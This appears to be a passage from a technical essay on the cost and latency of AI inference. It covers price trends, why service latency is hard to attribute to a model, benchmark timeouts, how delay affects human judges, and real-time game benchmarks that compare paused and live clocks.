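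Most of the difference between o3-preview and GPT-5.2 Pro comes from the number of attempts. o3-preview made 1,024 attempts per task, at about 56,000 tokens per attempt. If OpenAI billed for everything the model wrote, GPT-5.2 Pro used about as many tokens on a whole task as o3-preview used on one attempt. The improvement came from a better model, which cost more per token to run.

The choice of starting point also makes the fall in cost look larger. With only 6 attempts, o3-preview scored 75.7 percent at $26 per task. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 15 percentage points higher for a little less than half that cost, which is a large improvement but far smaller than 390-fold.

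The waiting time may hardly have changed from o3-preview's 13.8 minutes per task. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, GPT-5.2 Pro would take 11.5 minutes to write 69,000 tokens one after another. If latency had fallen as much as cost, it would have answered in about two seconds.

### How much of the price fall is due to hardware

Estimates across many models also show large falls in price. Epoch AI measured how quickly the price per token fell for models that reached given scores on six benchmarks. It fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, and 40-fold a year for models that matched GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions. Epoch warns that the fastest declines were also the most recent and may not last.

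The price per token can mislead when newer models use more tokens. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the cost of a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and about 12-fold a year on problems modelled on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The estimate for software repair was also close to 5-fold a year, but the data were too sparse to establish that the cost fell at all.

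Gundlach and colleagues then separated the causes. They used the trend for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, to remove most of the effect of competition on profit margins. Many providers can sell the same open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They divided that trend by the improvement in chips and called the remainder algorithmic progress. The factors in the table multiply to give the total.

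| Cause | Science questions | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithmic progress | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Remainder, attributed to competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total annual fall in cost | 5.3 | 11.7 |

If a science score cost $100 to reach, after a year cheaper hardware alone would cut that to about $70, and all the causes together would cut it to about $19. The margins of error are wide, and "algorithmic progress" covers several changes, including better training data and small models trained on the output of large ones. But the hardware figure has independent support from Epoch AI, which finds that the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold rose about 2.5-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, or about 40 percent a year.

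Most of the gain therefore reaches users through new models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows this with two price indices calculated from 21,024 list prices. The first follows individual models, whose prices fell by about 7 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The second holds capability constant to compare old models with new ones, and it fell by about 40 percent a year. Half of that fall happened in two months, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and the small versions of GPT-5 went on sale. The second index did not fall between January and July 2026.

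Zhu's 40 percent decline is much slower than the 5-fold or 12-fold declines that Gundlach and colleagues report, partly because they track the cheapest ways to reach a score, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. Zhu's result also depends on which benchmarks are used to measure capability. Leaving out six that may have leaked into training data reduced the estimated decline, though it hardly changed the ranking of the models.

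The price of a completed task is even less certain. Zhu calculated three series, all ending in July 2026. The series starting in April 2025 rises by 36 percent a year, the one starting in September 2025 more than doubles each year, and the one starting in March 2026 falls by 38 percent a year. The margins of error of all three include no change, so these results don't establish that the direction of the trend depends on the period. Zhu also took the number of tokens each model used from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and applied it to all the earlier months. For these reasons, Zhu withdrew the per-task finding in the paper's first version.

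Zhu also cites an Epoch estimate that the lowest cost of completing tasks at a given level has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023. He cannot test this estimate with his series, because they include only 14 of the 87 models Epoch used.

None of these studies measures waiting time. Gundlach and colleagues deliberately used the cheapest provider of each model, and cheap service is often slow because providers batch requests. Their results could be correct even if no user had received an answer sooner.

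### Frontier performance on a home computer

A personal computer can later match performance that once required a data centre, but usually by running a different model. Llama 3.1 405B occupies about 405 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A gaming graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold less than a tenth of it. A later model that achieved the same score with 30 billion parameters would fit on the card. With memory that reads 1.8 terabytes a second, the card could run it at up to 60 tokens a second.

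In that case, home computers would have reached frontier performance without any improvement in the card. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by a few months to a year. The delay for a home computer depends on how soon a developer can get the same performance from a model small enough to fit in its memory. It may be longer for abilities that need a lot of factual knowledge, since a small model can store less of it.

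This matters to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's parameters. Someone who downloads a very large model can't count on cheap hardware to run it quickly. But other people might use its answers to train a smaller model, which could run quickly on hardware they already have.

### AlphaProof and the 4.5-hour limit

AI results at the International Mathematical Olympiad seem to show a slow system becoming fast. Contestants have two 4.5-hour sessions, with three problems in each. In 2024, Google DeepMind used AlphaProof and a separate geometry program to solve four of the six problems. One solution took minutes, but others took up to three days. In 2025, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits.

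Going from three days for one problem to 4.5 hours for three cut the time at least 16-fold. At Erdil's rate of 25 percent per generation, faster chips would need about 12 generations to do this, but only a year had passed. More chips could also have shortened the parts of AlphaProof's search that ran in parallel, so nobody can calculate hardware's exact contribution without knowing how many chips each system used.

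The 2025 systems worked very differently from AlphaProof. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and people first had to translate the problems into it. For difficult problems, it generated many variations and trained on them during the contest until it could solve the original. The 2025 systems were general language models that read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs. They overtook AlphaProof by using a different method, on a different set of problems, so the 16-fold speedup was not a speedup of AlphaProof itself.

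A clearer example is the medical test in *Beyond Benchmarks*. The hardware stayed the same, so the whole improvement came from the model and the way it ran. With 48 requests running at a time on two Nvidia A800s, the reasoning model WiNGPT-3.0 took 5,926 seconds and scored 69.6. Its successor, WiNGPT-3.5, took 774 seconds and scored 76.2. It was 7.7 times as fast because it wrote less than a quarter as many tokens and generated each one about 1.7 times as quickly.

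Someone who only wants the answer has no reason to care whether the old system became faster or a new one replaced it, but the distinction matters when judging the old system's capability. AlphaProof's results in 2024 showed that machines could solve these problems, which was useful evidence that a faster machine would follow. They did not show that better chips would make AlphaProof itself fast.

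### Whether the newest systems respond sooner

The most capable systems have not generally become quicker, because developers use much of the extra speed to let them think for longer. Suppose a model writes 20,000 tokens at 50 tokens a second and answers in 400 seconds. If its successor writes ten times as many tokens on a machine that is 25 percent faster, the answer takes 3,200 seconds, or about 53 minutes. Brown's list of how long OpenAI's systems have worked on a problem is further evidence that systems are taking longer to answer.

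Gundlach and colleagues also find that the price of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as the price of reaching any given score fell. For example, if the price of inference falls to a tenth but a slightly better score requires a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

Progress depended more on higher spending in science than in mathematics. Among models on the frontier of price and performance, scores on the science questions improved about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant. Scores on the mathematics problems improved only about 15 percent more slowly.

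Rising costs are only indirect evidence of longer waits, because a developer may spend the extra money on parallel attempts, as OpenAI did with o3-preview's more expensive setting.

Record-breaking runs are not typical of how people use a new model. The same model may have a setting with little or no thinking that matches last year's best score in much less time. Gundlach and colleagues observed a similar change in prices, with a 10-cent run reaching roughly the mathematics score that had cost a dollar three months earlier. People satisfied with last year's performance can therefore expect it to become cheaper and perhaps faster, but those who always want the best available answer will probably keep waiting, because developers can use any time they save for more reasoning.

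Developers might stop doing this if extra reasoning no longer improved the answers, or if customers began to prefer speed. Erdil's analysis of prices suggests that customers already pay a lot for faster tokens. According to Epoch AI, demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Providers therefore have a reason to keep their machines heavily loaded, which makes everyone wait longer.

### Which slow results are likely to become fast

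Better hardware could remove some delays immediately. If System B spent its seven hours writing a short solution on an overloaded or outdated machine, better hardware would eliminate almost all of the wait. The upgrade would cost money but wouldn't require any new technology.

Delays from work that can be done in parallel are also likely to shrink. A system that tries a thousand independent approaches one after another could try them all at once with enough chips, and growing computing capacity makes this easier every year. The response would still take at least as long as the longest attempt it needs, plus the time to choose a winner. Searches whose size grows exponentially are the exception to this trend.

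The speedup from better hardware is harder to predict for long chains of reasoning. If System B wrote 1.28 million tokens in sequence, it would still take about 11 minutes at 2,000 tokens a second. If each generation of chips were 25 percent faster than the last, it would take about 32 generations to go from seven hours to System A's 20 seconds. A later model might find a much shorter route to the proof, as System A did, and this has been the more common way for slow results to become fast. But if every step depends on the one before and no shorter route exists, the delay will fall only as quickly as the time per step.

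Better hardware helps least with work that has to wait for something outside the model. Chang and colleagues measured a machine-learning research agent that spent 90 percent of its time running experiments, so even an infinitely fast model would have shortened the task by only a tenth. Better chips could also speed up those experiments, since they are computations, but would not shorten a clinical trial.

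## Whether latency can be attributed to a model

Predicting whether a delay will shrink requires knowing what caused it, and customers of a commercial AI service can rarely find out. They can measure only the time between sending a request and receiving the answer. During that time, the request may wait in a queue, share a chip with many others or travel to a distant data centre. The provider doesn't have to disclose any of this, or whether it has recently changed its chips. The measured latency therefore reflects the whole service, not only the model.

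### The same request every hour for five days

Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, measured how much response times vary when the model and the request stay the same. In July 2025 they sent the same request, for a detailed story of up to 512 tokens, to models from several commercial providers every hour for five days. Their tests covered 15 models and five providers in all.

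Llama 3.1 405B, accessed through the provider Together AI, took between 6.5 and almost 450 seconds to respond, a factor of 69. If both the fastest and slowest responses reached the full 512 tokens, the model generated 79 tokens a second in the fastest and just over one in the slowest. A 20,000-token proof would take about four minutes at the faster rate and nearly five hours at the slower one. The service would probably not stay that slow throughout a long proof, but System B's seven hours could plausibly come from slow service rather than a long chain of reasoning.

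Response times varied much more for some services than for others. The table gives each service's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its response times divided by their average. The last column, calculated from this coefficient, shows how many calls an evaluator would need to estimate the average response time with a standard error of 10 percent of that average.

| Model and provider | Coefficient of variation | Calls needed |
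|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google | 3.7% | 1 |
| GPT-4o, OpenAI | 36.8% | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Together AI | 135.2% | 183 |

Five days of hourly calls give only 120 measurements, too few for Llama 3.1 70B. The calculation assumes that each call is independent of the last. If slow hours come in runs, as when a fault lasts all afternoon, the evaluator needs even more measurements.

On 24 July, Llama 3.1 405B responded faster than Llama 3.1 70B, although it has nearly six times as many parameters. By Erdil's square-root rule, the larger model should run about 2.4 times slower on the same chips. Someone who compared the two models only on that day would have wrongly concluded that the larger one was faster. Bian and colleagues suggest that queues for scarce chips and fluctuations in the cloud provider's machines may explain the variation. They could not separate these causes, and they left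 it to later research to determine how much batching, scheduling and the model's own computation each contribute.

The coefficient of variation also depended on the request's location. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was 135 percent for requests from Wisconsin, 106 percent from Utah and 43 percent from South Carolina.

Customers can pay for a shorter wait. OpenAI sells a priority tier, which Bian and colleagues tested over three days in September 2025. With it, GPT-4o's average response time fell from 9.39 seconds to 5.08, and the coefficient of variation from 26 to 16 percent. Renting dedicated chips from Together AI also made response times steadier, but it cost more because the company charges by the minute.

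Part of the delay comes from the model. When Bian and colleagues fixed the number of tokens, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, was faster than both Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. When they gave four models four mathematics problems with no limit on output length, QwQ-32B took the longest because it wrote far more. Four problems are a small sample, but they illustrate why an evaluator should record the number of tokens as well as the time.

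It can even be unclear which model produced a response. Joshi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Fable 5 for 525 medical tasks in *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness*. Anthropic's safeguards can pass flagged requests, including harmless ones, to another model, Opus 4.8. The main working sessions used only Fable on 377 tasks, both models on 109, and only Opus on 39. An average over all 525 tasks would mix the response times of two models, even though the researchers had requested only Fable.

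### Delay in tests of accuracy

Evaluators who have no interest in speed still have to consider latency, because tests of agents usually have a time limit. Suppose an agent has five minutes for a programming task that takes 30 calls to the model and one minute of tool use. With GPT-4o's average response times from the September test, the agent would need 5 minutes 42 seconds on the standard tier and fail, but it would pass with the same program on the priority tier, where it would need 3 minutes 32 seconds.

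Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that success rates in the company's own tests seem to vary with the time of day, probably because response times depend on how many people are using the service. Anthropic describes this as anecdotal and has not measured the size of the effect.

Anthropic measured the effect of memory and processing power by running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent completes through a computer's command line. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic tried six settings, from strictly enforcing those amounts to removing the limits.

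With strict resource limits, 5.8 percent of tasks failed because of the infrastructure, often because a brief jump in memory use made the system shut the task down. At three times the recommended resources, this fell to 2.1 percent, but the success rate hardly changed, since most of the agents that crashed were not heading for a correct solution anyway. With no limits, infrastructure failures fell to 0.5 percent and the success rate rose by almost 4 more percentage points. The agent could now use methods that needed a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. From the strictest setting to the loosest, the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

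In a second experiment, on 227 problems from SWE-bench, five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. The two results show that the test environment can change a score by more than the gap between leading models. They do not measure the effect of latency, because Anthropic varied the computer the agent worked on, not the speed of the model. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

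A model's score can vary by chance from one run to the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, analyzes 60,000 attempts by three models on SWE-bench Verified. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was selected. An evaluator who sees a drop of that size when servers are busy therefore can't attribute it to latency without repeating the test at different times.

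Infrastructure problems can also remove questions from a test. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. The missing 23 problems could change a score on the full set by up to 4.6 points.

### Timeouts on Terminal-Bench

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have changed how they handle time limits. In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted a result that seemed to put its agent, OB-1, in first place. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that the company had given every task 30 minutes, although most had a five-minute limit. This lengthened the limit for 75 tasks, shortened it for three and left two unchanged.

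The maintainers removed the score because "timeouts affect task difficulty", and compared the agent to a student with extra time in an exam. OpenBlock Labs soon submitted a new result with the correct limits, and OB-1 returned to first place. The announcement does not give both scores, so we can't tell from it how much the extra time helped. Terminal-Bench lists the altered timeouts as an example in a later statement on cheating, and adds that the company says it did not know the change broke the rules.

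The official limits could be too tight as well. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 and released the result as version 2.1. In eight of the 28, at least one valid method could not finish reliably with the resources allowed. Others had contradictory instructions or depended on outside software that had changed. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared 19 agents on the two versions. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the order of the agents stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). Nobody has published how much of the rise came from fixing the resource limits alone.

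Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task eight hours. The maintainers set this limit using Anthropic's method, which is to run the tasks first with far more resources than necessary and then choose a limit that doesn't affect the scores. Terminal-Bench reports that the leading models now rarely or never run out of time. Sonnet 5 sometimes does, but it used 21.6 billion tokens on the whole test, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. Its timeouts may therefore be due more to how much it writes than to a slow service.

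The longer limit brings the benchmark closer to the solvability view. A temporary slowdown is less likely to lower a model's score, but the score no longer distinguishes an agent that finishes in ten minutes from one that takes seven hours. Evaluators who care about that difference have to report the time separately. Vals AI, a company that publishes model evaluations, does this for some entries on its Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard. For example, it lists a time of 17 minutes 8 seconds next to Nemotron 3.5 Lightning's score of 10.86 percent.

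### Where the clock starts and stops

Published running times are often not comparable because evaluators include different parts of the process. In the study by Joshi and colleagues, the latency of a Terminal-Bench task includes preparing the environment, doing the work, checking the result and shutting everything down. For HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians, latency excludes grading and machine setup. If preparation took one minute, the agent's work four and checking two, the latency would be seven minutes under the first definition and four under the second.

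Joshi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's figure of 4.28 minutes for a system called Sol Ultra on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI obtained this figure by simulation, so it doesn't measure the same thing as a clock that runs until the test environment has shut down.

Latency also has narrower technical meanings. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the time a model needs to process one batch of inputs. This definition excludes the time a request waits before its batch begins.

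Another choice is whether to time the model alone or together with its harness, the software that organises its work. Joshi and colleagues compared models' direct answers to 53 medical questions with answers from a harness that plans the work, assigns it to the model and reviews the result. With Fable, the harness increased the average time from 0.59 to 6.80 minutes and raised the score by almost 20 points, although more than half the individual answers scored lower after an adjustment for length. With Opus, the average time rose from 0.61 to 4.60 minutes and the score fell by about one point.

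### The effect of waiting on human judges

Some tests rely on people to judge a model's answers, and waiting can affect their judgement. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, asked 240 people in the United States to use GPT-4o for short writing or advice tasks. Their software held back the first token of each answer until 2, 9 or 20 seconds had passed, then displayed the text at the same speed for everyone. Each participant experienced only one of the three delays. Since the same model wrote all the answers, any consistent difference between the groups should come from the wait.

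On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the answers' thoughtfulness at an average of 5.76 after a 2-second wait, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also rated the answers as more useful after 9 seconds (6.44) than after 2 (6.19), but the 20-second group did not differ significantly from either. The delay did not significantly affect ratings for clarity, relevance, understanding or trust. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31 percent took it as a sign that the AI was thinking.

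NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, the university's summary of the study, warns that people might place too much trust in slow systems. This is possible, but the experiment does not directly support it, because the trust ratings did not change. The effects on the other ratings were small, at most about a third of a point, but they could still matter in a close comparison between two models if the judges see the answers arrive live. An evaluator can prevent this by showing every answer after the same delay.

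Controlling the delay was difficult even in this experiment. Tan and colleagues could delay an answer but not speed it up. They had to exclude 63 of 309 people because those people typically waited more than 20 percent longer than planned.

### Counting operations

Researchers were looking for alternatives to elapsed time before large language models became widely used commercial services. In *Green AI*, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) wanted AI papers to report efficiency as well as accuracy. They rejected elapsed time as a measure because it depends on the hardware, the number of processor cores and any other jobs running on the same machine. They recommended counting floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications needed to produce a result.

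A researcher can calculate this number from the model's design without running it. For example, multiplying a 1,000-by-1,000 grid of numbers by a list of 1,000 numbers takes a million multiplications and 999,000 additions. The total is the same on any chip, so it passes the test in the first premise of the hardware argument.

Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the operation count leaves out memory use and that two implementations of one model may do different amounts of work. *Towards Green Automated Machine Learning* (2021) objects that operation counts also depend on hardware, because the compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, can change the number of operations. This is true of the operations a chip performs. Schwartz and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating the count from the model's design, but this count may differ from the number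 the chip performs.

More seriously, the number of operations is a poor guide to latency. It doesn't show which operations have to wait for others, or how long the chip spends fetching data from memory. Suppose one network has 48 layers, each 1,000 units wide, and another has 12 layers, each 2,000 units wide. If the work in a layer grows with the square of its width, both networks need the same number of operations. But the first has four times as many layers to complete one after another, so it will often be slower on a chip that can do many operations at once.

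Dehghani and colleagues found that such differences can change which model looks more efficient. They enlarged an image-recognition network by adding layers or by widening the existing ones, and the better choice depended on whether they measured parameters, operations or speed. They also compared two language models with an ordinary one. The Universal Transformer uses the same parameters in every layer, so it looks efficient for its number of parameters but not of operations. The Switch Transformer has very many parameters but uses only some of them for each token, so the opposite is true.

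Later work supports this criticism. *The Framework Tax* (2023) concludes that counts of operations and parameters often fail to predict real speed. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026) revisits earlier findings that layers with equal operation counts can take different times to run, and cautions that some of those findings may have changed with newer chips.

An answer from WiNGPT-2.7 takes about the same number of operations whether the machine is batching 8 requests or 128, but in the test described earlier the wait was about 4 seconds with 8 requests and 17 with 128. Counting operations removes the provider's influence, but it also leaves out whether the work is serial or parallel, which affects how long any machine would need.

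### Timing models on the same hardware

An evaluator can measure latency in seconds but run every model on the same chips, with the same software and no other users. Dehghani and colleagues say a fair comparison of speed requires fixed hardware or an adjustment for the resources used. Differences in latency then no longer come from queues or from one provider's newer machines. This method works only for models the evaluator can install, so the developer of a closed model would have to run the test or provide access.

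The evaluator still has to choose the conditions. Salaria, Liu and Gonzalez (2025), in *Meta-Metrics and Best Practices for System-Level Inference Performance Benchmarking*, estimate that testing every combination of input length, output length and batch size for one model would take more than five years with a million chips. Their method at IBM tests a small selection of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, shortening the test outputs from 1,024 tokens to 128 made the measurements 2.7 times more efficient and kept 96.6 percent of the accuracy. They advise testing a range of batch sizes, because the best one depends on the model, the hardware and the purpose.

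A standard machine can also favour one model over another. A model that barely fits in the machine's memory may run badly there but well on a larger machine. The results become outdated as chips and software improve, and customers can't learn from them how long they will wait.

An evaluator who can't install the model can still remove some of the noise by calling it repeatedly. Suppose that, on a quiet day, a service takes 3 seconds to write 128 tokens and 17 seconds to write 1,024. The extra 896 tokens took 14 seconds, or about 16 milliseconds each. At that rate, the first 128 tokens took 2 seconds, leaving 1 second for the network, the queue and the input. With many calls of different lengths, the evaluator can fit a line to the fastest ones to estimate the response time without unusual delays. But even the fastest call ran on unknown chips alongside an unknown number of other requests,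 and discarding the slow calls hides waits that customers experienced.

Another approach is to set a latency limit and measure how much work an installation can do within it. In the WiNGPT-2.7 test, the two chips completed about 8 requests a second with 128 running at a time, and about 2 a second with 8 running at a time. If the limit for an average answer were 10 seconds, only the second result would count. Such a limit prevents a provider from advertising high throughput achieved by making everyone wait.

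Salaria and colleagues associate the industry benchmark MLPerf with this range of conditions, from single requests under strict latency limits to large batches. But MLPerf is more useful for comparing machines than models. According to Dehghani and colleagues, everyone in its training tests trains the same model to the same quality, so the results apply only to that model and quality level. Results under a latency limit are similarly narrow, because an installation that does best with a limit of 10 seconds may not do best with a limit of one second.

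Since every measure leaves something out, *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) recommends reporting several, preferably as curves of accuracy against each one, and keeping other conditions as constant as possible.

### What an evaluator can report

For a closed model, an evaluator can report the latency of the service but not of the model alone. The evaluator should state the exact model version, the dates and times of the calls, the region, the service tier and what the measured time includes. Anthropic recommends running tests at several times and on several days to average out noise. The median and the slowest few percent are more informative than a single average, which one 450-second call can distort. If the provider reveals token counts, including those for hidden reasoning, the evaluator should publish them too.

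To check whether latency is affecting an accuracy score, an evaluator can count the tasks that ended because time ran out and repeat them on a faster tier or with a much longer limit. If the agent completes many of them, the original score partly measured the speed of the service. Some of these tasks might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, and repeating tasks that failed for other reasons would help estimate how many.

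For an open model, the evaluator can also time the model on a stated machine and report the software version, numerical precision and batch size. The evaluator can calculate the number of operations and the length of the longest chain of dependent tokens from the model's design and output, and report those too. Other people can then repeat the measurement or estimate the latency on their own hardware.

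Token counts would also help explain System B's seven hours, even if B were closed. A bill for 20,000 tokens would suggest a slow service, while a bill for 1.28 million would suggest a lot of reasoning. The bill might not show whether B wrote those tokens in one chain or in many parallel attempts. Sol Ultra, for example, is a system of several agents, although a customer may think of it as one model. A wait of only a few minutes would suggest parallel work, but seven hours is consistent with either a single chain or 64 shorter attempts made one after another.

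## Tasks where the world keeps moving

System B's proof stays correct however long B takes, but in the kind of task behind Dennett's argument, the right answer changes while the system is deciding. A decision to overtake a lorry, for example, is right only while the opposite lane is empty, so an evaluator can't grade it without knowing when it took effect. Researchers can measure how much delay affects performance by running the same game with the clock paused while the model decides and with the clock left running.

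### Latency and action age

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, distinguish two delays that both start when the system observes the situation:

response latency = time of the response − time of the observation

action age = time the action takes effect − time of the observation

The action age is never shorter than the latency, and it is longer if the action has to wait for the game's next update, or tick. One version of Snake updates every 667 milliseconds. During one game, a model saw the board at tick 201 and chose to turn left, which was safe from that position. The response took 824 milliseconds, and by then the snake had moved one square further down, so the same turn led it into a fatal obstacle at tick 203.

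Because actions take effect only at ticks, a small change in latency can double the action age or leave it unchanged. Suppose the model receives the board state just after a tick. Responses that take 100 and 600 milliseconds both take effect at the next tick, with an action age of 667 milliseconds. A response that takes 700 milliseconds misses that tick and takes effect at the following one, with an action age of about 1.3 seconds.

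### The same games with the clock paused and running

Pan and colleagues built RealtimeBench, a set of 180 tasks in six types of game: Mario (a platform game), Snake (collecting food), Tetris (placing falling pieces), Temple (running and avoiding obstacles), River (steering and shooting) and Bird (flapping through gaps between pipes). The model reads a text description of the game and chooses from a list of legal actions. While it decides, the game continues with the previous control still active, so if Mario was running towards an enemy, he keeps running.

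Each type of game has a fixed target, and the score is the player's furthest progress as a percentage of that target. The target in Bird is 25 pipes, so a player that clears five pipes gets a score of 20. A score of 100 means the player reached the target, which isn't always the same as winning.

The main comparison is between GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and Jev, a decision model. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that decision models return a probability for each available option in one pass, without writing any text. GPT-6.1-sol, which Pan and colleagues ran at medium reasoning effort, took an average of 18.97 seconds per response, while Jev took 0.52 seconds. The table shows the scores on ten test tasks for each type of game.

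| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | Jev, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.2 | 29.3 | 6.2 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 39.7 | 0.1 | 15.0 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| Temple | 43.9 | 25.7 | 0.6 | 10.9 |
| River | 38.0 | 41.6 | 0.1 | 8.6 |
| Bird | 33.2 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| Average | 43.9 | 28.3 | 1.51 | 13.51 |

GPT-6.1-sol was better than Jev in every type of game except River when the clock was paused, but Jev was better in all six when the clock was running. GPT-6.1-sol's live score in Snake amounts to about one piece of food in ten games. Its median response in Mario took 25 seconds, during which the game advanced by about 250 frames.

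Pan and colleagues also ran the games faster. At double speed, Jev's average fell to 6.6, while GPT-6.1-sol's stayed at about 1.5 because it had little room to fall. But Jev scored slightly higher in River at 1.5 times normal speed than at normal speed, probably by chance, given how few tasks there were.

Fast responses did not guarantee a good score. Of the 13 models that Pan and colleagues tested with the live clock, StartLux 27B had the highest average score, 16.62, but it was one of the slowest decision models, at 0.82 seconds per response. The fastest, JevK5 4B, took a quarter of a second and scored 7.42. Four models that responded in under a second scored less than 5. One of them, Open-Jev-2B, took 0.41 seconds and scored 1.65, nearly the same as GPT-6.1-sol, which took 19 seconds per response. Readers can't tell from the live score alone which of these two models decides badly and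 which decides too late.

### Separating poor decisions from late ones

Pausing the clock simulates infinitely fast hardware. The model writes the same number of tokens as before, but no game time passes while it writes them. The paused score therefore measures the quality of the model's decisions without delay, and the drop from the paused score to the live score measures how much the delay hurts performance.

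GPT-6.1-sol scored 97 percent lower when the games ran in real time than when they paused while the model responded, and Jev scored 52 percent lower. The losses varied more between individual games. In River, Jev fell from 41.6 to 8.6, so most of its score there depended on the game pausing. In Bird, it scored about 7 in both conditions, so a faster chip would not have helped. Pan and colleagues suggest that delay may matter less in Bird because the model chooses a whole schedule of flaps in advance.

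A specific prediction therefore follows from the hardware argument. If only chip speed changed, GPT-6.1-sol's live score could rise to about 44 but not much further, because the rest of the shortfall remains even when the game pauses for the model to respond. This limit assumes that the provider doesn't use the extra speed for longer reasoning.

To match Jev's latency, GPT-6.1-sol would have to respond about 36 times as fast (18.97 ÷ 0.52). At Erdil's estimate of a 25 percent speedup per generation of chips, that would take around 16 generations. The factor also varies by game. Based on median response times, it is about 15 for Bird and 119 for Tetris, where GPT-6.1-sol usually took half a minute to respond and Jev a quarter of a second. Lower reasoning effort would close part of the gap without new hardware, but would probably lower the paused score somewhat.

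Nobody knows what GPT-6.1-sol would score at Jev's speed. If it kept the same share of its paused score as Jev does, it would average about 21, more than any model in the live comparison. This is a rough guess, because a short delay can hurt one model's plans more than another's.

Slowing the game down by a factor of 36 would have much the same effect as speeding up the model, but a five-minute game would then last three hours. At some pace between live and paused, the two models would do equally well. Someone who holds the solvability view would rank GPT-6.1-sol first based on the paused scores, although Jev scores higher on the live clock. On the budget view, both rankings are correct as long as the evaluator states the pace.

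### Other tests with a live clock

In an earlier experiment, delay changed the ranking of a larger group of models. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used HAZARD, a simulator in which an agent rescues valuable objects from a fire, a flood or a strong wind. HAZARD normally waits while the agent decides. Zheng and colleagues timed each decision and advanced the simulation by 30 frames for each second it took, while the agent stood still.

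The score is the share of the objects' total value that the agent saves, and damaged objects count for half. The paused figures in the table are averages over the three types of disaster.

| Agent | Seconds per decision | Value saved, paused | Value saved, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.05 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 4.00 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 | 5.46 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
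| GPT-3.5 | 2.54 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Fixed rules, no language model | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from first place to nearly last. Each decision took it about 390 frames, and the fire and flood scenarios last at most 1,500, so it completed only about four actions. The agent with fixed rules overtook most of the language models even though its own score did not change. Several of these models are old, but Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern in newer ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.46 to 0.11, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 0.39 to 0.13.

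The ranking was more stable in a shooting game for up to four players. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the game advance at fixed intervals whether or not the models had answered. It used intervals of 250 milliseconds, close to a person's simple reaction time, and 40 milliseconds, a common interval in robot control. Among its five main models, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on average and GPT-5.4 second, with the game paused and at each live setting.

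The order did change on one level, where four players cooperate to collect coins under fire. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.78 with the game paused, 0.13 at 250 milliseconds and 0.04 at 40. Qwen-3.5 27B, which Wang and colleagues ran on their own chip, responded in about 0.2 seconds, compared with 3.2 for Gemini. It scored only 0.21 with the game paused, but its scores of 0.18 at 250 milliseconds and 0.11 at 40 were both higher than Gemini's.

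In a contest, a model's live score depends on the other players' latency as well as its own. On the level where four players fight one another, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.21 when the game ran in real time, although its responses were no quicker, because the delay did more harm to its stronger opponents.

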